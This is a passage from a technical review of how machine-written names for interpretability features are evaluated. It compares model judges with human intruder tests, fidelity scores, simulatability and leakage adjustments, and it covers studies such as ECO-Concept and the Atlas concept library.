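When the same model writes and judges the names, as in SAEBench, a high score is even weaker evidence that people will understand them. An ambiguous name may score well because the model interprets it the same way both times. For example, the model might name a feature "court language" after reading tennis commentary, then associate the phrase with tennis again when judging new texts, while most people would expect legal terms. A judge from another company would reduce this risk, but models trained on similar text may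 share many associations that people lack.

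## Comparing model judges with people on the same features

Several researchers have checked model judges by giving people the same task. This is a fairer test than comparing GPT-4's predictions with people's ratings of token lists, because a model and a person doing different tasks can disagree without either being wrong.

### Finding the passage that doesn't belong

Paulo and Belrose leave the name out, partly because naming a feature involves many choices, such as the wording of the prompt, that can each change the detection score. The score therefore reflects the quality of the naming as well as the feature. They also question whether an understandable feature must have a meaning that fits in a short phrase. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can intuitively tell texts that activate it from texts that don't. For example, readers might recognise the same kind of dry understatement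 in four reviews without having a name for it.

They took features from four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Their intruder test has five steps.

1. A program sorts the passages on which a feature fires by strength and divides them into ten equal groups, or deciles.
2. It picks one decile at random and draws four passages of 32 tokens from it.
3. It adds an intruder, a passage on which this feature doesn't fire but another feature does.
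4. It highlights the tokens on which the feature fires. In the intruder it highlights about as many random tokens, so that the highlighting doesn't give the answer away.
5. The judge picks the intruder. The feature's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the deciles, and guessing produces 20%.

Their second method, example embedding scoring, replaces the judge with a small embedding model. A program takes a group of passages on which the feature fires, a group on which it doesn't, and one new passage of each kind. For the new passage on which the feature fires, it calculates

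Δ₊ = average similarity to the firing group − average similarity to the other group

If the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, Δ₊ is 0.2, so the passage is closer to its own group. The program does the same for the other new passage with the groups swapped. It repeats this with many passages and computes an AUC from the differences. The method is fast, but most of the AUCs were close to the chance level of 0.5, and the highest decile reached only 0.64 to 0.70.

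### Whether the feature or the name is at fault

A low detection score has at least two possible causes. The feature may have no recognisable pattern, or it may have one that the name doesn't describe. The intruder test doesn't use a name, so a low score there can't be caused by a bad one. Using both tests helps to tell these causes apart.

| Intruder score | Detection score | Likely explanation |
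|---|---|---|
| high | high | The feature has a recognisable pattern and the name captures it |
| high | low | The pattern is recognisable, but the name misses it |
| low | low | The judge sees no pattern, so rewording the name is unlikely to help |
| low | high | The name covers something that four passages don't reveal |

On 56 features, human intruder scores correlated at 0.50 with detection scores and 0.69 with fuzzing scores. Errors in the names could explain part of the gap between the methods. Fuzzing may also be closer to the intruder test because both highlight tokens, while detection doesn't.

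The bottom row of the table matters for features that respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a feature fires equally often on tennis and tax law. Four passages picked at random from those it fires on will all be about the same subject only one time in eight. Half the time, three will be about one subject and one about the other, so the odd one looks as much like an intruder as the real intruder does. The feature gets a low score, although the name "tennis or tax law" would predict perfectly when it fires.

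Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found this kind of mixture in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. For each expert in gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted when the model would use it. They had sorted features into about 50 clusters by meaning, and these 20 fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with about 16.6 for a random selection. An intruder test on such an expert would probably produce a low score, but a description that lists several of its subjects can still predict some of its behaviour. A low intruder score is therefore stronger evidence against a single obvious pattern than against a useful name.

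A high score also doesn't determine how specific the feature's name should be, because people will pick out a recipe from among four tennis passages whether the feature fires only on tennis or on all sports.

Accuracy can also depend on how strongly the feature fires. Human accuracy averaged 65% overall and 78% in the highest deciles. In another experiment, the feature fired on all five passages, but one came from a different decile. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, found a weakly firing passage among the strongest ones 51% of the time, but found a strongly firing passage among weak ones about 13% of the time, which is below chance. One possible reason is that the strongly firing passage looks like the most typical example of the feature's pattern, so the model picks one of the others.

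### How closely the models matched the researchers

Paulo and Belrose took the intruder test themselves and scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. They plot Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy for each feature without stating its average, but note that the human score was higher for most features. They consider this good news because it suggests that the model isn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

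A pass mark based on Claude's scores would also reject some features that people understand. Claude's scores correlate strongly with the researchers' (Pearson 0.84, Spearman 0.85), which supports using Claude to rank features but doesn't justify treating a score of 60% from Claude as equivalent to 60% from a person.

Other models had lower correlations with the human scores, although Gemini Flash 2.0 was nearly level with Claude.

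| Model | Correlation with human scores | Correlation with Claude's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 | |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders, barely more than chance. The larger models agreed slightly more with Claude than with people, but noise in the human scores may explain the difference. The researchers did only 10 to 20 tests per feature, while each model did at least 50. With 15 tests, the score of a feature whose true accuracy is 65% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Random errors of this size lower the correlation, so the true agreement between Claude and the researchers is probably somewhat higher than 0.84.

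On 40 features, the two people's scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. These correlations are uncertain because each feature had only three to five tests, so one lucky guess could raise a score by 20 to 33 percentage points.

The researchers also had an advantage over Claude because they saw several tests for the same feature and could remember earlier ones, while Claude started afresh each time. They shuffled the features to reduce this effect. Still, they had designed the test, and readers with no experience of autoencoders might find fewer intruders.

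### A 97.3% match and a correlation of 0.74

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a way of training autoencoders that discourages several features from sharing one concept. They used GPT-5-mini to check that the features remained interpretable, and tested this judge against three people recruited from a university. The 30 features in this test came from autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, some trained with the new method and some without.

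For each feature, the annotator read 15 passages on which it fired and wrote a name of up to 30 words. The annotator then predicted which of 15 new passages the feature would fire on. Each person made 450 predictions in total. In the machine version, a language model wrote the name and GPT-5-mini made the predictions.

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
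| Predictions that matched GPT-5-mini's | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| Correlation with GPT-5-mini's feature scores | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Chance agreement could inflate the match rate if the features rarely fired on the test passages. Jin and colleagues don't report how often the features fired, but in their sample prompt, for a feature that fires on words for round shapes, five of the 15 passages mention something round. If that share is typical, two people who each marked a third of the passages at random would agree 56% of the time, and a 97.3% match corresponds to a kappa of 0.94. If only one passage in 15 is positive, kappa is still 0.78. Chance is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the gap between the two figures.

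A better explanation is that the match rate counts single predictions, while the correlation compares scores for whole features. A feature's score is the share of its 15 predictions that are correct, and the correlation depends on how much these scores vary.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A person and a model each make 450 predictions about 30 features and disagree on 12 predictions, each about a different feature. The person is wrong in all six disagreements in the higher-scoring group and right in three of the six in the lower-scoring group.

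| The model's correct predictions per feature | Match rate | Correlation between feature scores |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 15 for half the features, 8 of 15 for the rest | 97.3% | 0.99 |
| 15 of 15 for 20 features, 13 of 15 for ten | 97.3% | 0.81 |
| 15 of 15 for 20 features, 14 of 15 for ten | 97.3% | 0.49 |

When nearly all scores are high, one disagreement can change a feature's rank. The real scores were probably bunched like this, because both kinds of autoencoder averaged about 0.92 in the main evaluation. The high match rate is good evidence that GPT-5-mini and people make similar predictions. The evidence that they would rate the same features worst is weaker, because with 30 features, an observed correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value from about 0.52 to 0.87.

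The study also provides little evidence about whether the machine-written names are clear, because every annotator worked from a name they had written themselves. As in ProxAnn, an annotator could have written an odd name and still predicted well from the pattern they had in mind. Testing the machine's names would have required annotators to make predictions from them without seeing the original passages.

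*C²R* uses its judge mainly to compare five autoencoder designs. When GPT-5 repeated the evaluation, it ranked all five in the same order as GPT-5-mini. But the top two averages were almost equal, at 0.924 with the new method and 0.921 without it. When Jin and colleagues retrained the autoencoders five times, the averages were 0.9309 and 0.9311, so the order of these two is not meaningful. The user study compared people with the judge on single predictions and on features, but it was too small to show whether people would rank the five designs the same way.

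### Choosing a name by its fidelity to the texts

A model judge can also select the best of several candidate names. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use a judge this way in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, where they look for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as a restaurant's star rating. They train a small autoencoder on embeddings of the texts, pick the features that best predict the outcome, and then name each feature in three steps.

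1. GPT-4o reads ten texts on which the feature fires strongly and ten on which it fires weakly, and writes a name for something that the first group has and the second lacks. It does this three times.
2. GPT-4o mini applies each name to 100 texts with strong firings and 100 with weak ones.
3. The program calculates each name's F1, treating the strong firings as positives and the weak ones as negatives, and keeps the name with the highest value. This F1 is the name's fidelity.

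The following names and numbers are invented, for a feature that fires on complaints about waiting.

| Candidate name | True of strong firings | True of weak firings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "complains about waiting for a table" | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| "waited over an hour" | 50 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "mentions a restaurant" | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

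The best name has the highest F1 here, but "mentions a restaurant" gets the same 0.67 as a name that is accurate but too narrow. Fidelity is therefore better for comparing candidates than for deciding whether a name is good enough. Using weak firings as negatives also makes the test harder than using random texts. If the feature fires strongly on angry complaints about waiting and weakly on mild ones, "angry complaints about waiting" will score higher than "complaints about waiting", although the broader name fits every text on which the feature fires.

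Movva and colleagues justify the focus on fidelity with a mathematical bound. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, where outcomes range from 0 to 1. The bound is

|S(name) − S(feature)| ≤ δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the named concept and without a firing)

Suppose a feature fires on 10% of reviews, and 70% of these are negative, compared with 20% of the others, so S(feature) is 0.5. If the name has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.9, it is true of 11.25% of reviews, and δ = 0.2 / 0.8875 = 0.23. The share of negative reviews must then differ by at least 0.27 between reviews that fit the name and those that don't, so the named concept is useful for prediction even though the name is imperfect. However, the bound uses precision and recall over all the texts, which the F1 from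 a balanced sample of strong and weak firings doesn't directly provide.

The fidelity score involves no human reader, but Movva and colleagues also compared their names with categories that Wikipedia editors assigned to articles. GPT-4o rated whether each name meant the same as the category (1), was related (0.5) or was different (0). GPT-4o mini then judged whether the name applied to each article, and F1 measured how well its answers matched the editors' categories.

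| Editors' category | Machine-written name | Similarity in meaning | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of *The Simpsons* | episodes of The Simpsons television show | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Atlantic tropical cyclones | hurricanes or tropical storms | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Roads in the northeastern United States | a New York State Route | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Musical performers, groups and composers | a rock band or a musical act | 0.5 | 0.39 |
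| Battles since 1800 | a historical battle | 0.5 | 0.36 |

GPT-4o rated the hurricane name a full match even though the name leaves out "Atlantic". The name would also fit articles about Pacific storms, which may explain its low F1. The road name received only half credit for meaning but identified the right articles more accurately. A model that compares the wording of two names can therefore miss differences that appear when someone applies the names to texts.

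Fidelity also doesn't prevent overlap, because the program scores each name separately. The final restaurant list includes "mentions rude or aggressive behavior from restaurant staff", "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and a third name about rude or unprofessional staff. Each might be an accurate name for its own feature, but a reader learns little more from all three than from one. A competing method explained slightly more of the variation in star ratings (77.5% against 75.5%), partly with names that restate the rating, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience".

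### Agreement on single names and on methods

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared a model judge with three graduate students on names that describe a feature's effect on a model's output. The names covered 100 features, half from Llama-3.1 8B and half from Gemma-2 2B. For each name, the judge and the students chose the matching set of texts from three options, each associated with a different feature.

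The judge passed the alternative annotator test against all three students, with a p-value of 0.03 and an allowance of 0.15. ProxAnn used the same test with a stricter allowance of 0.1. The judge's result supports using it in place of one student for single names. The result doesn't show how often the judge or the students chose correctly, or whether the judge would rank naming methods as people do.

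*RouterInterp* includes a similar check on single judgments. Two people and the model scorer did the same yes-or-no labelling, and the model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. This result is less reassuring if the two people often disagreed, because the model then had only a low standard to match.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) left one question out of its official metrics because agreement on it was low. The study concerns explanations of circuits, groups of components that carry out a task inside a model, so it is only indirect evidence about concept names. Two people and two model judges scored individual explanations, and the researchers compared the lower human score with the lower model score. On the excluded question, whether an explanation included a sound plan for validating it,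 kappa was only 0.48, and the two people also agreed with each other less than on other questions.

A model judge can agree with people on most names and still compare methods unfairly. Suppose the judge and people give the same verdict on 90% of names, and in every disagreement the judge accepts a long name that people reject. If half the names come from a method that writes long names and half from one that writes short names, the judge's acceptance rate is 20 percentage points too high for the first method and correct for the second. If the errors were random instead, they would largely cancel out over hundreds of names, and even a mediocre judge of single names could rank the methods correctly.

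A judge's bias matters more when the gap between methods is small. On gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues report an average explanation score of 0.49 for their method and 0.30 for one based on which tokens each expert receives. A bias of a few hundredths wouldn't reverse that order, but it could easily reverse the order of the top two designs in *C²R*, whose scores differ by 0.003.

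## ECO-Concept: ratings, intruder tests and prediction on one set of concepts

Researchers usually compare one automatic measure with one human task, so it is hard to tell whether different measures would favour the same concepts. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied three automatic measures and two human tests to concepts from four methods on seven datasets. They ran a third human test on two of the datasets. One of the four methods is their own classifier, ECO-Concept, which learns partly from a model judge's feedback.

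### A classifier trained on a judge's feedback

ECO-Concept learns its concepts first and names them afterwards. The language model RoBERTa turns each word of a text into an embedding, and attention to each word is divided among 20 concepts. The classifier adds up each concept's attention over the text and predicts the label from those 20 totals alone, which makes it a concept bottleneck. Training also pushes each concept to respond to passages that are similar to each other and different from those that other concepts respond to.

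The concepts can still be hard to understand at this point, so a second stage adds feedback from language models.

1. GPT-4o reads the ten texts on which a concept fires most strongly, along with the attention on each word. It sums up what the strongest parts share in at most ten words, or answers "No relation found".
2. GPT-4o mini gets this name and other texts on which the concept fires. It marks each word 1 if it is related to the name and 0 if not.
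3. A program adds up the squared differences between the marks and the concept's attention. Training reduces this mismatch, with more weight on the concepts that matter most to the predictions. If GPT-4o found no relation, every mark is 0, so training suppresses the concept.
4. GPT-4o names the concepts again. Those with an unchanged meaning stay fixed, and the rest go through another round. Three rounds were enough on every dataset.

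Suppose GPT-4o names a concept "appearance of the beer", and the concept's attention is 0.8 on "golden", 0.7 on "yellow" and 0.5 on "easy". GPT-4o mini marks the first two words 1 and the third 0. The squared differences add up to 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.38. Most of this comes from "easy", so training mainly lowers the attention on that word. Researchers use the same name-and-predict loop to score names, but here a poor match changes the concept instead of the name. The feedback stage left accuracy largely unchanged or lowered it slightly, and ECO-Concept still did at least as well as a plain RoBERTa classifier on all seven datasets.

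### Six measures

The other three methods were Cockatiel and Concept-Shap, which extract concepts from a classifier after training, and ProtoTEx, which classifies texts by comparing them with learned prototypes. The human participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment service, and three people answered each question.

| Measure | What it measures | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable meaning | Share of concepts with a clear shared meaning | GPT-4o, apparently with its training prompt |
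| Distinctiveness | Share of concepts that don't repeat another | a language model |
| Coherence | How closely related the ten words that most activate a concept are (the C_v score) | word counts |
| Intruder test | Whether people can find the odd one out among four highlighted texts | 42 people |
| Ratings | Consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility, each from 1 to 5 | 42 people |
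| Prediction | Whether people can predict the classifier's output from its explanation | 24 people |

For the ratings, people saw a concept's name with three texts that strongly activate it. "Clarity" meant how easily they could identify the concept's meaning with those texts in view, so a vague name could get a high rating if the texts made the meaning clear. ECO-Concept had the highest average rating on all four questions in every dataset. This is good evidence that people preferred its concepts, but it doesn't show that they could distinguish clarity from relevance. People rated every concept, including those GPT-4o couldn't name. If they saw "No relation found" in place of a name, GPT-4o's output probably lowered their ratings.

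### Comparing the automatic measures with the intruder test

The table shows averages over the seven datasets, which cover restaurant, beer, hotel and film reviews, news topics, true and false news on Twitter, and citations in scientific papers.

| | Identifiable meaning | Distinctiveness | Coherence | Intruders found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO-Concept | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Cockatiel | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
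| Concept-Shap | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| ProtoTEx | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

ECO-Concept came first on all seven datasets in the intruder test and in distinctiveness. It came first in identifiable meaning on every dataset except Twitter, where Concept-Shap scored 0.80 and ECO-Concept scored 0.60. It also came first in coherence on every dataset except hotel reviews, where Cockatiel scored 0.49 and ECO-Concept scored 0.48.

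Each score in the intruder test is based on 60 answers, three for each of 20 concepts, and ECO-Concept beat the runner-up by only one answer on both the Twitter and scientific citation datasets. Over all seven datasets, people found 339 of 420 intruders with ECO-Concept and 306 with Cockatiel. That gap is unlikely to be pure luck, although three answers about the same concept are weaker evidence than answers about three different concepts.

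The published scores also show whether the automatic measures rank the other methods as people do. Four methods form six pairs on each of the seven datasets, or 42 in all, and the intruder test ranks one method above the other in 40 of them. The next table counts how often each automatic measure ranked the same method higher as the intruder test did.

| | All 40 pairs | The 19 pairs without ECO-Concept |
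|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 38 | 18 |
| Distinctiveness | 34 | 13 |
| Identifiable meaning | 31 | 11 |

If we exclude ECO-Concept, which wins almost everywhere, GPT-4o's verdicts on meaning matched people's little better than chance, while a simple coherence score based on word counts matched people almost perfectly. The coherence result is surprising because such scores did so poorly on neural topic models. One reason may be that each comparison here averages over 20 concepts, which cancels out many errors. Another may be that related vocabulary in the passages both raises the coherence score and makes an unrelated passage easy to spot. The paper gives no results for single concepts, so coherence might still be a poor way to find the unclear ones.

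GPT-4o also found no meaning in many concepts that people apparently recognised. On film reviews, it found a clear meaning in only 7 of Cockatiel's 20 concepts, but people identified 83% of the intruders. Recognising only those seven concepts and guessing on the rest would have given them about 51% (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.25). GPT-4o had the harder task, because it had to state one meaning that covered all the strongest passages, while a person only had to pick the text least like the others from a set of four.

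### Predicting the classifier's output

Explanations should help people predict a classifier's output, and simulatability is the extent to which they do. Sun and colleagues tested this on beer reviews and news topics, the two datasets that people found hardest to classify unaided. Participants first classified 20 texts from each dataset without help. They then saw one method's explanation of each text, including how much each concept contributed to each possible class, and predicted the classifier's output.

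| | Beer: intruders found | Beer: outputs predicted | News: intruders found | News: outputs predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | | 0.808 | | 0.708 |
| ECO-Concept | 0.750 | 0.983 | 0.900 | 0.867 |
| Cockatiel | 0.633 | 0.967 | 0.767 | 0.833 |
| Concept-Shap | 0.483 | 0.833 | 0.683 | 0.783 |
| ProtoTEx | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.750 | 0.783 |

The results of the two human tests differ most for ProtoTEx on beer reviews. People found only half of its intruders, yet its explanations raised their prediction score from 0.808 to 0.950, two answers out of 60 behind ECO-Concept. Concept-Shap did slightly worse than ProtoTEx on intruders, and its explanations hardly improved predictions.

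Participants can't have reached 0.950 just by judging the beer reviews correctly. Sun and colleagues chose texts on which every classifier was right 80% to 90% of the time, so someone who always gave the true label would have matched the classifier on at most 90%. With ProtoTEx, people must have predicted some of the classifier's mistakes, so they did learn something about its output from the explanations.

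The explanations may have simply given participants the answer. Suppose an explanation shows that concept 4 contributes 0.7 towards "positive" and concept 11 contributes 0.2 towards "negative". Anyone can predict "positive" from this without knowing what either concept means. The participants' confidence is consistent with this, since it fell from 4.52 without an explanation to 4.28 with ProtoTEx's, even though their predictions improved. But confidence also fell slightly with ECO-Concept's explanations, to 4.45, so lower confidence doesn't reliably show that people failed to understand the concepts.

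### Explanations that give away the label

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by never showing participants an explanation of the text whose output they must predict. Participants first read a description of the task and sometimes a list of the classifier's important concepts. They then see example texts with the classifier's predictions, possibly with explanations. Finally, they predict the classifier's outputs for new texts without any explanations of them. A high score therefore requires learning something general about the classifier, such as that it treats any mention of price as a complaint. If Sun and colleagues had used this design, ProtoTEx's numbers alone would have been of little help to participants.

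An alternative is to keep the explanations and correct for the leak. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) counts an explanation as leaking if a model can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the text. It then calculates how much the explanations improve predictions in each group and gives the groups equal weight:

adjusted score = ½ × (average gain with leaking explanations + average gain with the others)

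Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak, and accuracy rises by 20 percentage points with those 80 but falls by 5 points with the other 20. The overall gain is 15 points, but the adjusted score is 7.5.

An explanation can leak and still be good, since a good reason often makes the conclusion obvious. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* estimates that explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. With rates that high, half of the adjusted score depends on the few explanations that don't leak. At 97%, only about 2 of 60 answers would concern such explanations. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) also warns that heavy leakage can defeat the adjustment.

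*ConSim* used language models instead of people to make the predictions. When GPT-4o mini knew the names of the classes, it did no better with explanations than without them, probably because it classified the texts itself. When *ConSim* replaced names such as "Surgeon" with "Class_0", explanations clearly helped.

A follow-up paper, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), found that hiding the class names favors concept names that restate the class labels. It added a deliberately empty method whose only concepts are the classes themselves, so it explains a prediction of "surgeon" with the concept "surgeon". This reveals nothing about how the classifier works, but it shows the model what "Class_0" stands for, and the empty method scored higher than every real one. Replacing the class names inside the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, since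 a synonym could also reveal the class.

The same study found that, when class names are visible, prediction can fail to distinguish a good description from a poor one. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method used words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" to describe a concept that supports "dentist". Another used "scholarship", "professor" and "faculty" for a concept that counts against "dentist". Both methods had an average prediction score of 0.712. Explanations made the clearest difference on emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the model couldn't easily solve the task on its own. The models tested had at most 15 billion parameters and no reasoning step, so the results may not apply to stronger ones. *ConSim* also acknowledges that there is no proof that model simulators would rank explanation methods as people do.

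Sun and colleagues' measures would not detect names that restate the label either. Their illustration of ECO-Concept for film reviews includes the name "Overall Enjoyment", which nearly restates the label "positive". People would probably find such a concept coherent, clear and relevant, and it would help them predict the output.

### Concepts shaped by a judge's approval

Training a classifier with a model judge may produce concepts that score better with the judge than with people. This is a particular concern for identifiable meaning, because ECO-Concept was apparently trained and evaluated with the same GPT-4o prompt. ECO-Concept's average lead over Cockatiel was 0.18 on that measure and 0.08 on the intruder test (about 0.10 after correcting for guessing). The two scales aren't equivalent, but a gap in this direction would be expected if training had inflated the judge's scores.

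The human results are still good evidence that ECO-Concept didn't merely fit its concepts to GPT-4o's judgments. People found more of its intruders on every dataset, and that test depends on the highlighted texts, not on GPT-4o's wording. The training was also fairly mild, since GPT-4o still found no meaning in 3 to 8 of the 20 concepts on each dataset after it.

Much of ECO-Concept's advantage may come from something other than the judge. One table appears to describe the classifier before it received any feedback. Its average for identifiable meaning was already 0.62, compared with 0.68 after feedback and 0.50 for Cockatiel. Average coherence rose from 0.48 to 0.52 with feedback, and because this score comes from word counts, the improvement can't be due to a language model's preferences. Sun and colleagues report no human tests of the version without feedback, so people's preference for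 ECO-Concept doesn't show that the feedback made its concepts easier to understand.

Training on the feedback could also favour shallow concepts, just as revising a codebook until coders agree can. GPT-4o mini can easily mark, word by word, where a concept fires if it fires on "delicious" and "tasty", but not if it fires on faint praise. An intruder is also easier to spot among texts that all mention tasty food, so the judge's verdicts and the intruder scores could both improve even if the explanations became less informative.

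Sun and colleagues checked the judge by asking people to rate their agreement with its output from 1 to 5. In one survey, 42 people saw ECO-Concept's names with three of the texts that activate each concept most strongly. In another, 21 people saw the words that GPT-4o mini had highlighted, but only for concepts in which GPT-4o had found a meaning. Average agreement on the seven datasets ranged from 4.14 to 4.63 for the names and from 4.18 to 4.62 for the highlighting. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments align closely with people's.

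That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The ratings suggest that the names are plausible, but people tend to agree with any reasonable answer they are shown. The surveys didn't test whether people would reject deliberately wrong names, or overly broad ones such as "comments about beer", which is true of any three beer reviews. The surveys also covered only ECO-Concept's own concepts, so they can't show whether GPT-4o was equally fair to the other methods. It may not have been, since it rejected most of Cockatiel's film-review concepts even though people found 83% of the intruders.

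## The Atlas library: whether people arrive at the same names

People who see a name beside its evidence can approve it without asking whether they would have chosen it. To avoid this, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, had people write their own concept names before anyone rated the machine-written ones. The machine-written names came from Atlas, a library of 33,732 concepts that the researchers' own company, Guide Labs, had built.

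Guide Labs uses Atlas to train Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters and a concept bottleneck. The model learns to detect Atlas's concepts while it learns to predict text. A user can see which concepts contributed to an output, or strengthen or weaken a concept to change what the model writes. A misleading name would therefore affect both the explanations and the adjustments.

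### From tags to named concepts

Atlas starts from short phrases about small pieces of text and groups them into concepts.

1. A program splits 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers and code, into 44 million chunks. A chunk is a run of sentences of about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code.
2. Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, writes 10 to 15 tags for each chunk, such as "icy-satellites". This produces about 500 million tags, of which 14 million are different.
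3. An embedding model turns each tag into a vector, and a program sorts the vectors into 80,000 clusters. "Missing pet", "missing pet incident" and "missing dog" should end up together.
4. Mistral rates the coherence of sets of ten tags from each cluster on a scale from 1 to 10. A cluster needs at least 9 for the tags nearest its centre, 8 for random tags and 7 for the tags at its edge.
5. Mistral reads 50 to 100 tags from each remaining cluster, with frequent tags more likely to be included, and writes a name of one to six words and a one-sentence description.
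6. A program finds concepts with very similar names and descriptions, and a language model writes one new name for each group. Two or three rounds of merging leave about 33,600 concepts.

The other 126 or so come from fixed lists of tone, demographic and alignment labels. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier account of the method, reports that the coherence thresholds removed 17,443 clusters and left 62,557.

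Testing the edge of a cluster as well as its centre matters because the central tags can be closely related while the outer ones are not. A cluster about missing pets might also contain "missing persons" and "pet food" at its edge, which a check on the central tags alone would miss. But the centre and edge thresholds apply before merging, which can make a concept less specific again. In the first round, the program links two concepts if their similarity is above 0.95. If A is that similar to B and B to C, all three can end up in one group even if A and C are less alike. Later rounds lower the merging threshold to 0.90 and then 0.85.

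The examples that Monson and colleagues published show how a name can drift from its tag and even from its own description.

| Tag | Concept name | Description |
|---|---|---|
| character-conflicts | Interpersonal disputes | Tensions between individuals or groups |
| icy-satellites | Planetary moons | Natural satellites with icy compositions |
| tidal-dissipation | Gravitational effects | Energy loss due to tidal forces |

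"Interpersonal disputes" fits its description well. "Planetary moons" is broader than its description, because the Earth's moon isn't icy. "Gravitational effects" is broader still, since it also covers falling apples and planetary orbits. All three names are clear, but a reader who sees only the names will expect the last two concepts to appear in many more texts than match their descriptions.

### Rating the assigned concepts

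Madsen and colleagues then checked whether concepts fit the chunks to which Atlas had assigned them. They gave Mistral each chunk with the names and descriptions of its concepts, and Mistral rated how strongly each concept was present on a scale from 1 to 5. Across 12.2 million concept-chunk pairs, the mean rating was 3.50, and 98.0% of pairs scored at least 2, the threshold for success.

That pass mark is permissive. Mistral's instructions define a 2 as a weak or tangential connection, or only a surface-level mention, so a restaurant review that briefly mentions that the writer parked nearby could count as a match for "parking". A 2 is also hard to tell from a failing 1, which a text gets if it uses related vocabulary without being about the concept. The two published figures are consistent with up to 47% of the pairs scoring exactly 2, if enough of the others scored 5. Madsen and colleagues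 chose the low threshold to keep minor details as well as main topics.

The check also covers only the concepts that Atlas assigned. Suppose a chunk describes a flooded hospital whose insurer refuses to pay, and Atlas assigns "floods" and "hospitals" but not "insurance disputes". If both assigned concepts score 5, the chunk gets a perfect average. The omission matters for training because Steerling-8B's training objective treats an unlabelled concept as absent. Like other ratings that use only texts on which a concept fires, the check also wouldn't penalise a very broad name such as "scientific topics".

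Steerling-8B trains on labels from a smaller model that learned to assign the concepts, because running Mistral on the whole corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens would have been expensive. On chunks held back from the smaller model's training, its assignments had a mean of 2.94, compared with 3.50 for the original ones. A name can therefore suit the texts it came from better than the texts the smaller model later attaches it to.

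People rated a sample of 50 chunks. On matched samples, their ratings were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that Mistral's scores are, if anything, conservative. That may be true on average, but similar averages don't show that people and Mistral agree on particular names, and the paper doesn't report the correlation between the two sets of ratings.

Average scores for individual concepts also look less favourable than in the earlier account. Monson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the vast majority of concepts scored between 3.5 and 4.5. In the 2026 check, the concepts' average scores had a mean of 3.51 and a standard deviation of 0.41, which suggests that about half fell below 3.5. Most names still seem at least moderately related to their texts.

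### Fluent names and meaningful names

These ratings can't establish whether the names mean anything to people because, as Madsen and colleagues explain, a language model can write a fluent name for unrelated texts. Suppose a cluster holds "river bank", "bank loan" and "bank shot" because they share a word. A model might name it "Banking and related activities", and a model judge that sees the same tags might accept the name. The risk is greater in Atlas because the same Mistral model wrote the tags, rated the clusters, named them and judged the results.

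Human approval doesn't fully solve the problem if people see the name first, as they did in the ECO-Concept surveys. A stricter test hides the name and checks whether people can find any concept in the evidence.

### Phase 1: naming a concept from its words

Madsen and colleagues sampled 100 concepts, ten from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from all the others combined. The subject areas are based on the Library of Congress Classification, a system for arranging library books. The sample covers a wide range of subjects, but science makes up 38% of Atlas and only 10% of the sample, so simple averages over the sample don't represent Atlas as a whole.

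For each concept, annotators saw a list of "lifted words", which are unusually common in the chunks to which Atlas assigned the concept. A word's lift is

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

P(w | c) is the word's frequency in chunks with concept c, and P(w) is its frequency in all chunks. Suppose "moon" makes up 0.5% of the words in chunks about planetary moons and 0.005% of all words. Its lift is then 100. The word "the" has a lift of about 1 because it is equally common everywhere.

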